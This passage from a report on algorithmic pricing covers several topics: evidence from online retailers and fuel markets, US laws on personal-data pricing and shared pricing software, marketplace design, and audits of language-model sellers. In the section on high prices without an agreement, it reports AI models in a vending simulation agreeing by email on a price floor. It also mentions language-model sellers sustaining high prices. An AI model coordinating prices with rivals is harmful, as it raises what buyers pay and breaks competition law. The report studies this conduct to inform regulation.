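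The estimated saving for car owners over ten years is very uncertain, ranging from £163 million to £3 billion. Coen, Gavazza and colleagues report in *Regulating Inaction* that car insurers responded by offering more products and dividing the market more finely, which gave them other ways to separate customers who shop around from those who don't. Customers who rarely search for a better deal still pay substantially more.

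## Fuel stations and online shops: evidence from real markets

Researchers studying a real market usually see only prices, not the costs, algorithms and profits they would know in a simulation. They have to infer the rest from how often a price changes and how quickly it follows a rival's. Some patterns from the simulations also appear in real markets. Among large online retailers, those that can change prices faster charge less than slower ones. Fuel margins rose in Australia after one retailer lost its up-to-date view of rivals' prices, and in Germany where all the stations in a small local market seem to have adopted pricing software. On Amazon, pricing software lowered prices at first, but some sellers then found a way to raise them again.

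### Hourly, daily and weekly prices

Brown and MacKay gathered data on pricing speed before they developed their theory of coercion. From April 2018 to October 2019, they recorded 3.6 million hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens, the five largest online sellers of such products in the United States. They anonymize the retailers as A to E.

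| Retailer | When it can change prices | Products with a price change on an average day | Price compared with A for the same product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any hour | 37% | – |
| B | Any hour | 9% | 6.6% higher |
| C | Once a day, early morning | 0.8% | 9.6% higher |
| D | Once a week, just after midnight on Sunday | 2% | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, just after midnight on Sunday | 2% | 33% higher |

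The gaps are even wider for products that all five retailers sold, with D charging 36% more than A and E 40% more.

To find out whether the fast retailers react to slow ones, Brown and MacKay compared weeks when D changed a product's price with weeks when it could have but didn't. In the three days after a change at D, retailer A made 0.8 more price changes to the same product than its usual 5.7, and B made 0.3 more than its usual 0.9. This suggests that both use software that takes rivals' prices into account. However, Brown and MacKay counted price changes without recording their direction, so the result does not show that A and B were undercutting D. The full reaction also took two or three days, far longer than the 90 seconds that one software company advertises.

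The price gaps fit the theory that a fast seller undercuts a slow one and both end up above the competitive price, but they could also arise because some retailers pay more for their stock or have customers who care less about price. Brown and MacKay could check only part of this. They compared packs with identical packaging but different numbers of tablets, since shipping costs should add a similar amount to the price of each. The part of the price that stayed the same across pack sizes did not account for most of the gaps. With five retailers and one type of product, it is hard to separate the effect of speed from other differences between retailers that update hourly and those that update weekly.

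Brown and MacKay also fitted their model to the retailers' average prices and market shares, then calculated what would happen if all five set prices at the same time. Compared with that case, the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered consumer surplus by 4%. The fastest retailers gained the most. The calculation assumes that the theory is right, so it estimates how large the effect could be but does not test whether it exists.

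Faster pricing requires new systems and changes to how a company manages marketing and stock, which makes it harder for slow retailers to catch up. In the model, sellers also have a reason to keep their speeds different, because prices would fall to the competitive level if both reacted equally fast and neither could commit to a rule. The largest companies have still invested heavily in speed. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, cited by Brown and MacKay, Amazon estimates that it can detect a price change almost anywhere on the internet within hours for thousands of its most popular products.

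### A fuel retailer that lost sight of its rivals

A legal settlement in Australia created something closer to an experiment. The country's five largest fuel retailers (BP, Caltex, Woolworths, Coles and 7-Eleven) used to share the prices of all their stations through a platform called Informed Sources, which updated every 15 or 30 minutes. Drivers could not see these data. The competition authority took the companies to court, and under the settlement Coles left the platform in April 2016. Informed Sources then sent people to record prices at most of Coles's Melbourne stations once a day, so the other four retailers could still track Coles, but Coles could no longer track them as quickly.

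In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) studied fuel prices, mainly using data from 682 stations in Melbourne from May 2015 to December 2017. Wholesale fuel prices are public, so the researchers could calculate each station's margin directly, which is rarely possible for online shops.

Fuel prices in Melbourne move in cycles. Stations raise their prices sharply, then undercut each other day by day until the margin is close to zero. After Coles left the platform, the undercutting slowed and the cycles grew longer. Coles often kept a price for several days, while its rivals changed theirs daily. Byrne and colleagues estimate that margins rose by 5.9 cents per litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at the other four, an increase of about 50%. According to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly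 rivals* (2026), these increases were similar to those that tacit collusion among the same retailers had produced in Perth.

The researchers explain the result with a simple model of two sellers at opposite ends of a street, in which the slow seller sets its price first. As in Brown and MacKay's model, a difference in speed alone raises both prices, because the slow seller knows that its rival will respond. The table compares the changes the model implies with the estimates for Melbourne.

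| Change | Slow seller in the model | Coles | Fast seller in the model | Coles's four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | +50% | +5.9 cents | +25% | +3.4 cents |
| Market share | −25% | −33% | +25% | +45% on average |
| Profit | +12.5% | +4% | +56% | +38% to +77% |

In both cases all sellers earn more, but those that can still react quickly receive most of the gain. The model's sellers start with equal profits and end with a 42/58 split, which gives a Jain's index of 0.97. Drivers in the model buy the same amount of fuel at any price, so all the extra profit comes from them.

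The profit figures for Melbourne are less certain than the margins. Byrne and colleagues did not have the companies' accounts, so they used a model of where commuters buy fuel to estimate a total gain of A$33 million a year. That looks low, because the competition authority had estimated that one extra cent per litre would cost Australian drivers about A$190 million a year. Melbourne has roughly a fifth of Australia's population, so an increase of at least 3.4 cents should cost its drivers well over A$100 million. Most of that would go to the retailers, so the A$33 million may cover only part of the fuel sold in the city.

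The timing is not perfect either. Coles's prices began to diverge in March 2016, a month before its contract with the platform ended. Byrne and colleagues suggest that Coles may have lost access to the data before it had to stop supplying its own, and they left March and April out of their estimates. Prices in Sydney changed in a similar way, but Coles had left the platform there too, so Sydney cannot show what would have happened otherwise. A decision by Coles to charge more across the country for some unrelated reason could have looked much the same. The researchers found no mergers or large changes in demand or costs that would explain the shift. (Two of the five had worked for the competition authority on the case, and a third for 7-Eleven.)

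The Melbourne data are evidence about unequal speed, but they do not show whether software or people chose the prices. In a follow-up, *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024) warn that removing only one company from a price-sharing platform may not disrupt coordination.

### German stations that seem to have adopted software

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that in German markets with two or three fuel stations, margins rose only if all of the stations adopted pricing software. If one fast seller were enough to raise prices, margins should have risen as soon as a single station adopted it.

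German stations have to report every price change to a public authority in real time, but they do not have to report what software they use. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, describe the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, the team found the week with the sharpest change in each of four habits:

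- how many times a day it changed its price
- how quickly it responded to rivals
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather

A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, around when such software became widely available in Germany.

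Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, for instance if a manager who expects more local demand buys software and raises margins in the same month. To reduce this problem, the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise software for all its stations, and that decision should not depend on conditions around any one of them. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%, in line with the gains software companies advertise.

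The effect was much weaker at stations without a local competitor. This matters because software could raise margins by predicting demand better, but that should help a local monopolist too. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all the stations had adopted the software than where none had. In a draft of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) estimated that margins in two-station markets rose by 3.2 cents per litre and prices by 4 cents, so a driver filling a 50-litre tank would pay €2 more.

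Two further results resemble those of simulated learners. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one might expect if it needed time to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to cut their price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Assad and colleagues interpret this as the software learning that undercutting is unprofitable. However, a fixed rule to match price cuts would produce the same response without any learning. Brown and MacKay likewise think that either collusion or mutual commitment to pricing rules could explain the German results.

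It is less clear why a lone adopter had no effect. Perhaps the difference in speed was too small, since every station in Germany could look up its rivals' current prices. Coles, by contrast, faced four rivals with better information.

The main weakness is that nobody knows which stations used the software. If a brand changed its pricing policy in 2017 for another reason, many of its stations could have changed suddenly and raised their margins at the same time, and the method would attribute the increase to software. The results also depend on how adopters are defined. The 2021 draft used three habits instead of the final version's four, and some of the three were different. It classified about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated an average margin increase of 9%, compared with 15% in the final version. The estimate for markets where every station had adopted changed less, from 38% to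 almost 40%.

### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

Many sellers on Amazon's marketplace offer identical products, so a slightly lower price can win a large share of sales. Sellers can buy repricing software that slightly undercuts the cheapest rival until the price reaches a minimum the seller has chosen. If two sellers use this rule, the price soon falls to or below the higher of their two minimums.

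In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff (2024) used marketplace data to study sellers who started using pricing software. On average, these sellers lowered their own prices by 16.9% and market prices fell by 9.7%, so buyers benefited at this stage.

Software companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage rivals to raise theirs. A rival that always undercuts by a few cents will follow the price up, and the undercutting then starts again from the higher price. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, both competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted such a strategy. A market price that first fell by 9.7% and then rose by 11.4% would end up within 1% of where it began.

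Musolff's model suggests that prices could rise further, because when one seller undercuts and another resets, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. As a made-up example, suppose buyers purchase 40 − p units a day at a price of p, and supplying the product costs nothing. The monopoly price is then 20. If the market price falls by 1 a day from 26 to 14 and then jumps back to 26, the average price is also 20. The sellers' combined profit averages 386 a day, compared with 400 at a constant price of 20. Consumer surplus averages 207 a day, compared with 200 at the constant price and 800 if competition pushed the price down to cost. Buyers who can wait for the low point of the cycle do better than these averages suggest.

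Resetting is similar to the anchor-and-harvest pattern among language-model sellers, in which one seller keeps returning to a high price and another sells just below it. But resetting takes only a few lines of fixed rules, and neither seller has to learn or plan. Musolff found that price cycles were still relatively rare, even among products for which at least one seller used a repricing tool. The model predicts that if the available software stayed the same, cycles could become much more common and prices could rise significantly.

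Simple pricing rules can also go wrong without any strategy behind them. Brown and MacKay mention two sellers of the same book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, so each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million.

### Do sellers with software win more sales?

Amazon's product pages feature one seller's offer in the "buy box", next to the add-to-cart button. A seller that often appears there has a considerable advantage. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, developed a way to detect sellers that set prices by algorithm. Their data covered four months and more than 1,500 best-selling products, according to Splinter's *How to not get screwed on Amazon*.

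Researchers at Northeastern University found that Amazon was much more likely to feature sellers that used pricing algorithms, even though their prices could be higher than those of other sellers (*Northeastern researchers find that Amazon might not always be pitching you the best prices*). Customers who accept the featured offer without looking further may therefore pay more than they need to.

Sellers that automate their prices may win Amazon's buy box because they are larger, ship faster or have better ratings, rather than because of the automation. A convincing test would follow the same sellers before and after they adopt the software. Winning the buy box is also only a rough measure of sales, since some customers choose another offer. It doesn't measure profit either, because a seller that doubles its sales by halving its margin on each sale earns no more than before.

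### Hidden costs, algorithms and profits

None of these studies could directly measure how evenly rivals shared profit, the figure that simulations report most often. The Melbourne estimates come closest, but they rely on a model of demand. The German researchers knew stations' prices and wholesale costs but not how much fuel each one sold. If two stations have the same margin but one sells twice as much fuel, that station earns two thirds of their combined profit before fixed costs.

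For online shops, even the margin is usually unknown. A low price at a fast retailer could reflect cheaper supplies, thinner margins or both. Prices alone cannot show whether buyers are benefiting from an efficient retailer's lower costs or whether every retailer has a high margin, which would suggest weak competition.

The algorithms are also hidden, and Clark and Ershov point out that they could not tell whether competing stations used the same software. The same pattern of margins could arise if a shared supplier coordinated rivals' prices using data from all of them, or if separate programs reacted to each other in ways that kept prices high.

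In a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, Bramante studied commercial repricing programs on an online marketplace by competing against them with a custom-built one. The commercial programs were often less sophisticated than expected, but even simple ones could behave collusively under some market conditions. High prices are therefore not evidence that sellers use advanced AI.

### Possible benefits for buyers

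Defenders of algorithmic pricing argue that it better matches supply to demand. A shop that quickly cuts prices when demand is weak can sell goods that would otherwise stay on the shelf. Raising prices when stock runs low leaves some units for customers who need them most and can afford them. Brown and MacKay accept that algorithms may respond more efficiently to changing demand, and Clark and Ershov think companies should be able to use all available data to set prices. But neither team measured unsold stock, shortages or waste, so we can't tell from their data how large this benefit is.

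There is some evidence of lower prices, most clearly the 9.7% fall in Amazon market prices after sellers started using repricing tools. According to the 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues, German stations without local competitors charged less at the top end of their price range after adopting pricing software, but their average prices and margins did not change significantly. Drivers who had to buy at the most expensive times would have gained, though others may have paid slightly more.

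Algorithms may also reduce what sellers spend on advertising. Marketplace sellers bid against each other for prominent advertisements, and higher bids raise the cost of each sale. If their software learns to bid less, charging lower prices can become profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports a pattern that fits this idea, in which the link between algorithm use and prices shifts downwards as it becomes harder for customers to search for alternatives. That could mean that algorithms lower prices where searching is difficult, or only that they raise them less there. The paper also finds that the marketplace could increase its profit by adjusting its commission while sellers and consumers still benefited.

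## What laws and platform rules do about pricing algorithms

Competition law mainly targets sellers that agree on prices and powerful sellers that exclude their rivals. Since 2025, several American states have also restricted shared pricing software and prices based on shoppers' personal data. None of these rules caps the prices that separately owned agents reach on their own. They also do not require rival sellers to earn similar profits, so a seller does not break the law just because its software earns 96% of a market's profit.

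| Harm | Main rules in the United States | What they leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers agree on prices, directly or through shared software | Section 1 of the Sherman Act, state laws on shared pricing software, settlements with software companies | High prices that separate agents learn independently |
| One seller uses its power against rivals | Section 2 of the Sherman Act, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act | Most fast pricing by sellers without a monopoly |
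| Sellers treat buyers unequally | State laws on personal-data pricing | A high price that everyone pays |

### Prices based on shoppers' data

Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey all restricted personal pricing in 2026. The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) is already in force. The bans in Connecticut and New Jersey start in the summer of 2027. Proskauer's *From Data Brokers to DNA* (2026) summarises Connecticut's ban, and the New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) contains New Jersey's.

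| | Maryland | Connecticut | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 October 2026 | 1 July 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Sellers | Food shops of at least 15,000 square feet, food delivery services | Retailers, food delivery services | Anyone who sells groceries |
| Products | Food exempt from sales tax | Consumer goods and services | Groceries, including cleaning products, toiletries and pet supplies |
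| Ban | Using personal data to set a higher price | Using personal data to set a customised price | Using personal data to set or vary a price |
| Who can sue | The state | The state | The state and consumers |

Other businesses in Connecticut may use personal data to raise an online price, but they will generally have to display "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". A New York bill to restrict personal pricing was awaiting the governor's decision at the end of July, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting ‘Surveillance’ Pricing for Groceries* (2026).

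All three laws allow discounts and loyalty programmes, which shops could use to charge customers different prices. In the earlier example, a shop wants to charge a richer customer 6 and a poorer one 4. It could post a price of 6 for everyone and send the poorer customer a coupon worth 2. This would probably be legal in Maryland, which bans only higher prices and exempts promotional offers.

New Jersey's stricter law requires a discount to be a genuine reduction from a recent regular price, and a loyalty programme to publish its terms and apply them uniformly. But it still allows coupons based on a customer's own purchases, and a late amendment removed the requirement that all members receive "uniform" benefits.

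According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), Maryland's attorney general must give a seller 45 days to correct a violation before taking action, and cannot act if the seller corrects it. The seller may have earned extra revenue in the meantime. A seller that doesn't correct the violation faces fines of up to $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 for a repeat violation. The attorney general's office expected to need a lawyer and a technologist to enforce the law, at about $325,000 a year.

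New Jersey can fine violators up to $10,000 for a first offence and $20,000 for later ones. It is also the first state to let consumers sue over this kind of pricing, according to Skadden (2026). Legislators dropped a clause that would have let the attorney general claim at least $50,000 in damages for each violation.

### The dispute over personal prices

Supporters argue that personal pricing is unfair because shoppers cannot see it or protect themselves from it. In a press release from the State of New Jersey, Attorney General Jennifer Davenport said that grocery prices should depend on a product's cost, not on what "invasive data collection" suggests a shopper would pay. Damon King of the New Jersey Institute for Social Justice added that low-income communities and communities of colour are less able to adjust when prices rise.

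The Connecticut business association CBIA was more critical. It welcomed changes to the state's final bill but said in *Privacy Law Expansion Has Major Business Implications* that companies would still face new compliance obligations. Privacy advocates want tighter rules. EPIC's *NJ Governor Signs Grocery Surveillance Pricing Ban with Private Right of Action* recommends extending New Jersey's ban beyond groceries and narrowing its exemption for loyalty programmes.

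The laws may change little for supermarkets at first. *Connecticut Becomes Second State to Restrict Dynamic Pricing* (Food Trade News, 2026) reports that most supermarkets still rely on ordinary promotions, digital coupons and loyalty programmes instead of individual prices. If so, the laws will cost retailers little for now and won't save shoppers much.

It would help to have better evidence on how common personal pricing is. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer and competition law, published initial findings from a study. According to the Maryland note, FTC staff found that retailers can base individual prices on details such as mouse movements and items left in an online basket. The study did not show how much more shoppers pay as a result.

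Equal prices also have drawbacks. In the example of the two customers, the poorer one pays 5 under a single price instead of 4. Equal-price rules can also weaken competition between sellers. A supermarket that charges every shopper the same high price complies with all three laws.

New Jersey will also bar shops from adopting electronic shelf labels for a year from 1 February 2027, while a state agency studies them. Shops that already have the labels may keep and repair them. The labels let shops change prices without sending staff round the aisles, so the moratorium could preserve differences in how quickly shops can change prices. In Brown and MacKay's model, such differences raise prices.

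### Agreements through shared software

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Rivals can break it without talking to each other if they coordinate through a common supplier. In a 2024 court brief, the FTC and the Justice Department argued that landlords may not jointly rely on an algorithm to set rents, even if they sometimes depart from its recommendations.

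The best-known case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department accused the company of using competing landlords' private data to push up rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software may not use competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent, and may train only on such data that is at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

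Competitors' use of the same pricing software supplier does not by itself prove an illegal agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled for Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. On appeal, the guests who sued no longer claimed that the hotels had agreed with each other, and they did not allege that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

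Some states have added their own rules. In 2025, New York banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It bans using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and also bans coercing someone into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends.

"Coercing" means something different in California's law than in Brown and MacKay's model. The law protects a business that someone pressures to follow the software's recommendation, but it would not help a slow seller whose rival threatens to undercut its price.

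The law defines a common pricing algorithm broadly, as one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. A language model might fit that definition if two shops both give it their rivals' public prices. The shops would break the law only if they also took part in an agreement or coerced someone.

### Training on rivals' private data

Some methods in the retail and railway simulations trained each seller's critic on data from all the sellers. If real rivals pooled their sales, stock levels and planned prices for this purpose, they would have made an agreement, which is missing when agents learn separately.

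American courts judge an exchange of information between competitors by its likely effect on competition, so not every exchange is illegal. The legal risk is greater when the data are recent, detailed and private and the sellers control much of the market. An agreement among a town's main shops to pool last week's sales figures would therefore be risky even if each agent maximised only its own seller's profit. European Union law is stricter in one respect, because rivals can break it by exchanging their future pricing intentions, even without proof that prices rose.

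The RealPage settlement separates training from use, as the simulations do. After training, a MADDPG actor sets prices from its own observations, so it could meet the settlement's condition on use. Its critic trains on rivals' private data, so it would fail the condition on training unless those data were at least a year old. The settlement does not decide what is lawful for other companies, but it is a useful guide to what the Justice Department will accept.

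An age limit on data may not achieve much if sellers' habits change slowly. An agent could learn from year-old data that a rival always matches price cuts, and use that knowledge today. A seller can avoid the legal problem by training its agent against simulated rivals, using only public prices and its own sales records.

### High prices without an agreement

AI models in Andon Labs' vending simulation agreed by email not to sell below $2.15. Competition law has long forbidden companies to make such agreements. Independent Q-learners, by contrast, exchange no messages and form no agreements. In the United States, a seller may generally watch its rivals' public prices and respond to them, even if everyone ends up charging more.

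Coercion is even less like an ordinary cartel. MacKay and Weinstein explain in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) that enforcers must find an agreement between sellers, but in the markets the paper describes, each seller pursues its own interest. A single company with a better algorithm can start the process, so they conclude that antitrust law cannot solve the problem.

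Similar prices and punishment of price-cutters, the usual signs of collusion, may also be absent. In February 2022, MacKay and Weinstein found the same pack of allergy medicine for about $17, $14 and $13 at three online shops. A shopper who pays $13 may think competition is working, although all three prices could be above the competitive level.

Laws against abuse by a single seller also fit coercion poorly. To prove predatory pricing in the United States, a plaintiff generally has to show that a seller charged less than its costs and could expect to recover the loss later. In the earlier example of full coercion, the fast seller threatens to charge 0.69, which is above its cost of zero, and it never has to carry out the threat because its rival complies. Buyers are harmed by a high price, and American law does not forbid high prices in themselves, even when a monopolist charges them.

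Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act may weaken MacKay and Weinstein's conclusion, because it lets the FTC challenge "unfair methods of competition" even when companies have made no agreement. The FTC's 2023 complaint against Amazon uses Section 5 to challenge Project Nessie, a pricing program. The FTC alleges that the program raised Amazon's prices where it predicted that other shops would follow. Amazon disputes this, and a judge let the claim proceed in 2024. A win for the FTC would show that Section 5 can apply to a company that raises its rivals' prices without their agreement. Section 5 still might not apply to an ordinary marketplace seller, which has far less influence over other shops than Amazon does.

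### Limits on information and speed

MacKay and Weinstein propose regulating prices more directly, by limiting how often sellers can change them or by prohibiting algorithms from relying on rivals' prices. Later research suggests that either rule could leave prices high.

A ban on using rivals' prices would prevent a fast seller from punishing a price cut. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that a seller can keep prices high by choosing its own prices at random, without responding to its rival. Agents can also learn indirectly what a rival is doing. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, an agent that could not see its rival's price learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. The market price averaged 0.26 near the end of that run, compared with 0.36 in a run where the agent could see its rival's price. Both were far above the competitive maximum of 0.126. A ban would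 also stop shops from automatically matching a cheaper competitor.

Limits on repricing would have to apply to all sellers. In Melbourne, margins rose after one fuel retailer became slower than its rivals, so slowing down only some sellers could make matters worse. If all sellers changed prices at the same times, no seller would have a speed advantage. In Brown and MacKay's model, a seller that could still commit to a pricing rule would then raise prices only slightly.

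Buyers may pay more when sellers that learn independently set prices simultaneously. In Murthy and Pandey's simulation, sellers charged considerably more when they changed prices at the same time than when they did so at random times. Since 2001, Western Australia has required fuel stations to announce the next day's price and keep it for 24 hours, but retailers in Perth still coordinated on higher margins. Limiting price changes to one a day can remove a seller's speed advantage without making sellers compete harder.

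### Choices a marketplace can make

Online marketplaces can impose such limits on their sellers without a new law, by deciding how often sellers may update prices and which pricing software they may use. Whether a marketplace wants lower prices depends on how it makes money.

Brown and MacKay considered a marketplace that earns a commission on sellers' profits but also wants to keep its customers. It chooses how much faster one of two sellers can react and how firmly that seller can commit to a pricing rule. Both settings range from 0 to 1.

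| What the marketplace values | Best speed advantage | Best commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus at least as much as sellers' profits | 0 | 0 |
| Consumer surplus half as much | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Consumer surplus a quarter as much | Slightly above 0.5 | 1 |
| Sellers' combined profit only | About 0.8 | 1 |
| The fast seller's profit only | 1 | 1 |

A marketplace that values buyers and sellers equally gives neither seller an advantage, and prices stay at the competitive level of 1.00. If it values only the sellers' combined profit, it makes one of them considerably faster, which raises prices without the marketplace having to ask the sellers to coordinate. With a speed advantage of 0.8, the model gives prices of about 1.84 for the fast seller and 1.98 for the slow one. The sellers' combined profit rises from 1.50 to 1.98, while consumer surplus falls from 2.25 to 1.10.

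Such a marketplace would earn less if the fast seller repriced at maximum speed, because this would push the rival's price above the level that maximises the two sellers' combined profit. A marketplace that also sells its own products has a reason to take the speed advantage for itself, which would reduce its rival's share of the profit as well as raise prices. The European Union's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from ranking their own products more favourably than those of other sellers, but that rule does not ensure that other sellers can reprice as fast as the platform.

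These results come from a model with two sellers in which the marketplace's commission does not affect prices. Many real marketplaces charge a percentage of the sale price, which can change what sellers want to charge. Competition from other marketplaces also gives a platform a reason to care about buyers.

### Steering buyers to cheaper offers

A marketplace can also give sellers more reason to cut prices. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules that show a product to more buyers if its seller lowers the price. They used economic theory and simulations of Q-learning sellers.

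A new calculation for the two-seller market used throughout this report shows why such rules can help or backfire. Suppose the marketplace shows each buyer only the cheapest product, picking one at random when prices are equal. Without this rule, a seller that undercuts a cartel can raise its profit from 33.7 to 41.2. With the rule, the cartel's best price is about 1.80, and each seller earns about 28 on average. Undercutting that price by one cent nearly doubles a seller's profit, to about 55.

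If this temptation drives prices down to cost, consumer surplus rises to about 100, compared with 71.5 at the ordinary competitive price. But if the sellers keep colluding, it is only about 29, less than the 32.7 that buyers would get from the cartel without the rule. Buyers are worse off in that case despite the lower price because they have lost the choice between two products.

Sellers can keep prices high under such a rule by taking turns to be the cheapest. In simulations by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, lowering prices sometimes required rules that treated sellers differently based on their past behaviour. These rules made it harder for sellers to rotate sales and share profits. A marketplace may therefore have to treat sellers less fairly, at least for a while, to be fairer to buyers.

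### Testing the whole pricing system

Bichler and colleagues argue that regulators cannot judge a language-model seller by its prompt or its underlying model alone. The same model produced very different prices depending on what it saw and how often it acted. They suggest testing the complete system in several markets and against different kinds of rivals. The tests should vary:

- whether the agent sees rivals' prices
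- whether it gets raw records or a summary
- whether it names one price or assigns probabilities to several
- how often it updates its prices
- how much of the past it remembers

They also want sellers to record the model version, the prompt, the information the agent received, its memory, the price it recommended, how the program selected the final price, and any human changes. These records could also help enforce existing laws by showing whether an agent had used rivals' private data or a shopper's personal data. Marketplaces could give agents delayed or summarised market information instead of raw price histories, though this would not guarantee competitive prices.

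The computing costs need not be high. Suppose an auditor tests an agent against six kinds of rivals in three markets, with ten runs of 300 periods for each combination. If the agent calls its language model once per period to set a price, the test would take 54,000 calls, or $540 at an assumed one cent each. Testing every combination of two versions of the five features would raise the cost to $17,280. Building a realistic simulation of the seller's market would probably cost more. Realism matters because, as the giftware study showed, a poor estimate of how buyers respond to price can make almost any price increase look profitable.

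Ten runs can easily miss a rare outcome. In Lee's market of four Gemini sellers, prices stayed far above even the joint-profit level in four of 20 runs. At that rate, ten runs would miss the outcome about 11% of the time. If it occurred in only 5% of runs, they would miss it about 60% of the time. The agent may also meet a rival that the auditor did not include, and its owner can change the prompt the day after the test. Average prices can also hide how sellers interact, so Bichler and colleagues recommend that regulators look at individual transactions over time.

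*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that uses the data a seller's algorithm collects. Roughly, a seller fails if it could have earned noticeably more by systematically replacing some of its prices with others, given the market conditions at the time. In the market that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study, the learner could pass, but the seller that deliberately kept prices high would fail, because it could have earned far more by slightly undercutting the learner every time.

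The test would be less fair to a victim of coercion. Given the prices its rival actually charged, the slow seller would appear to be passing up profit by not undercutting, but the fast seller's response would have wiped out the gain. A regulator that relied on this test alone could accuse both sellers of keeping prices high when only one had chosen to.
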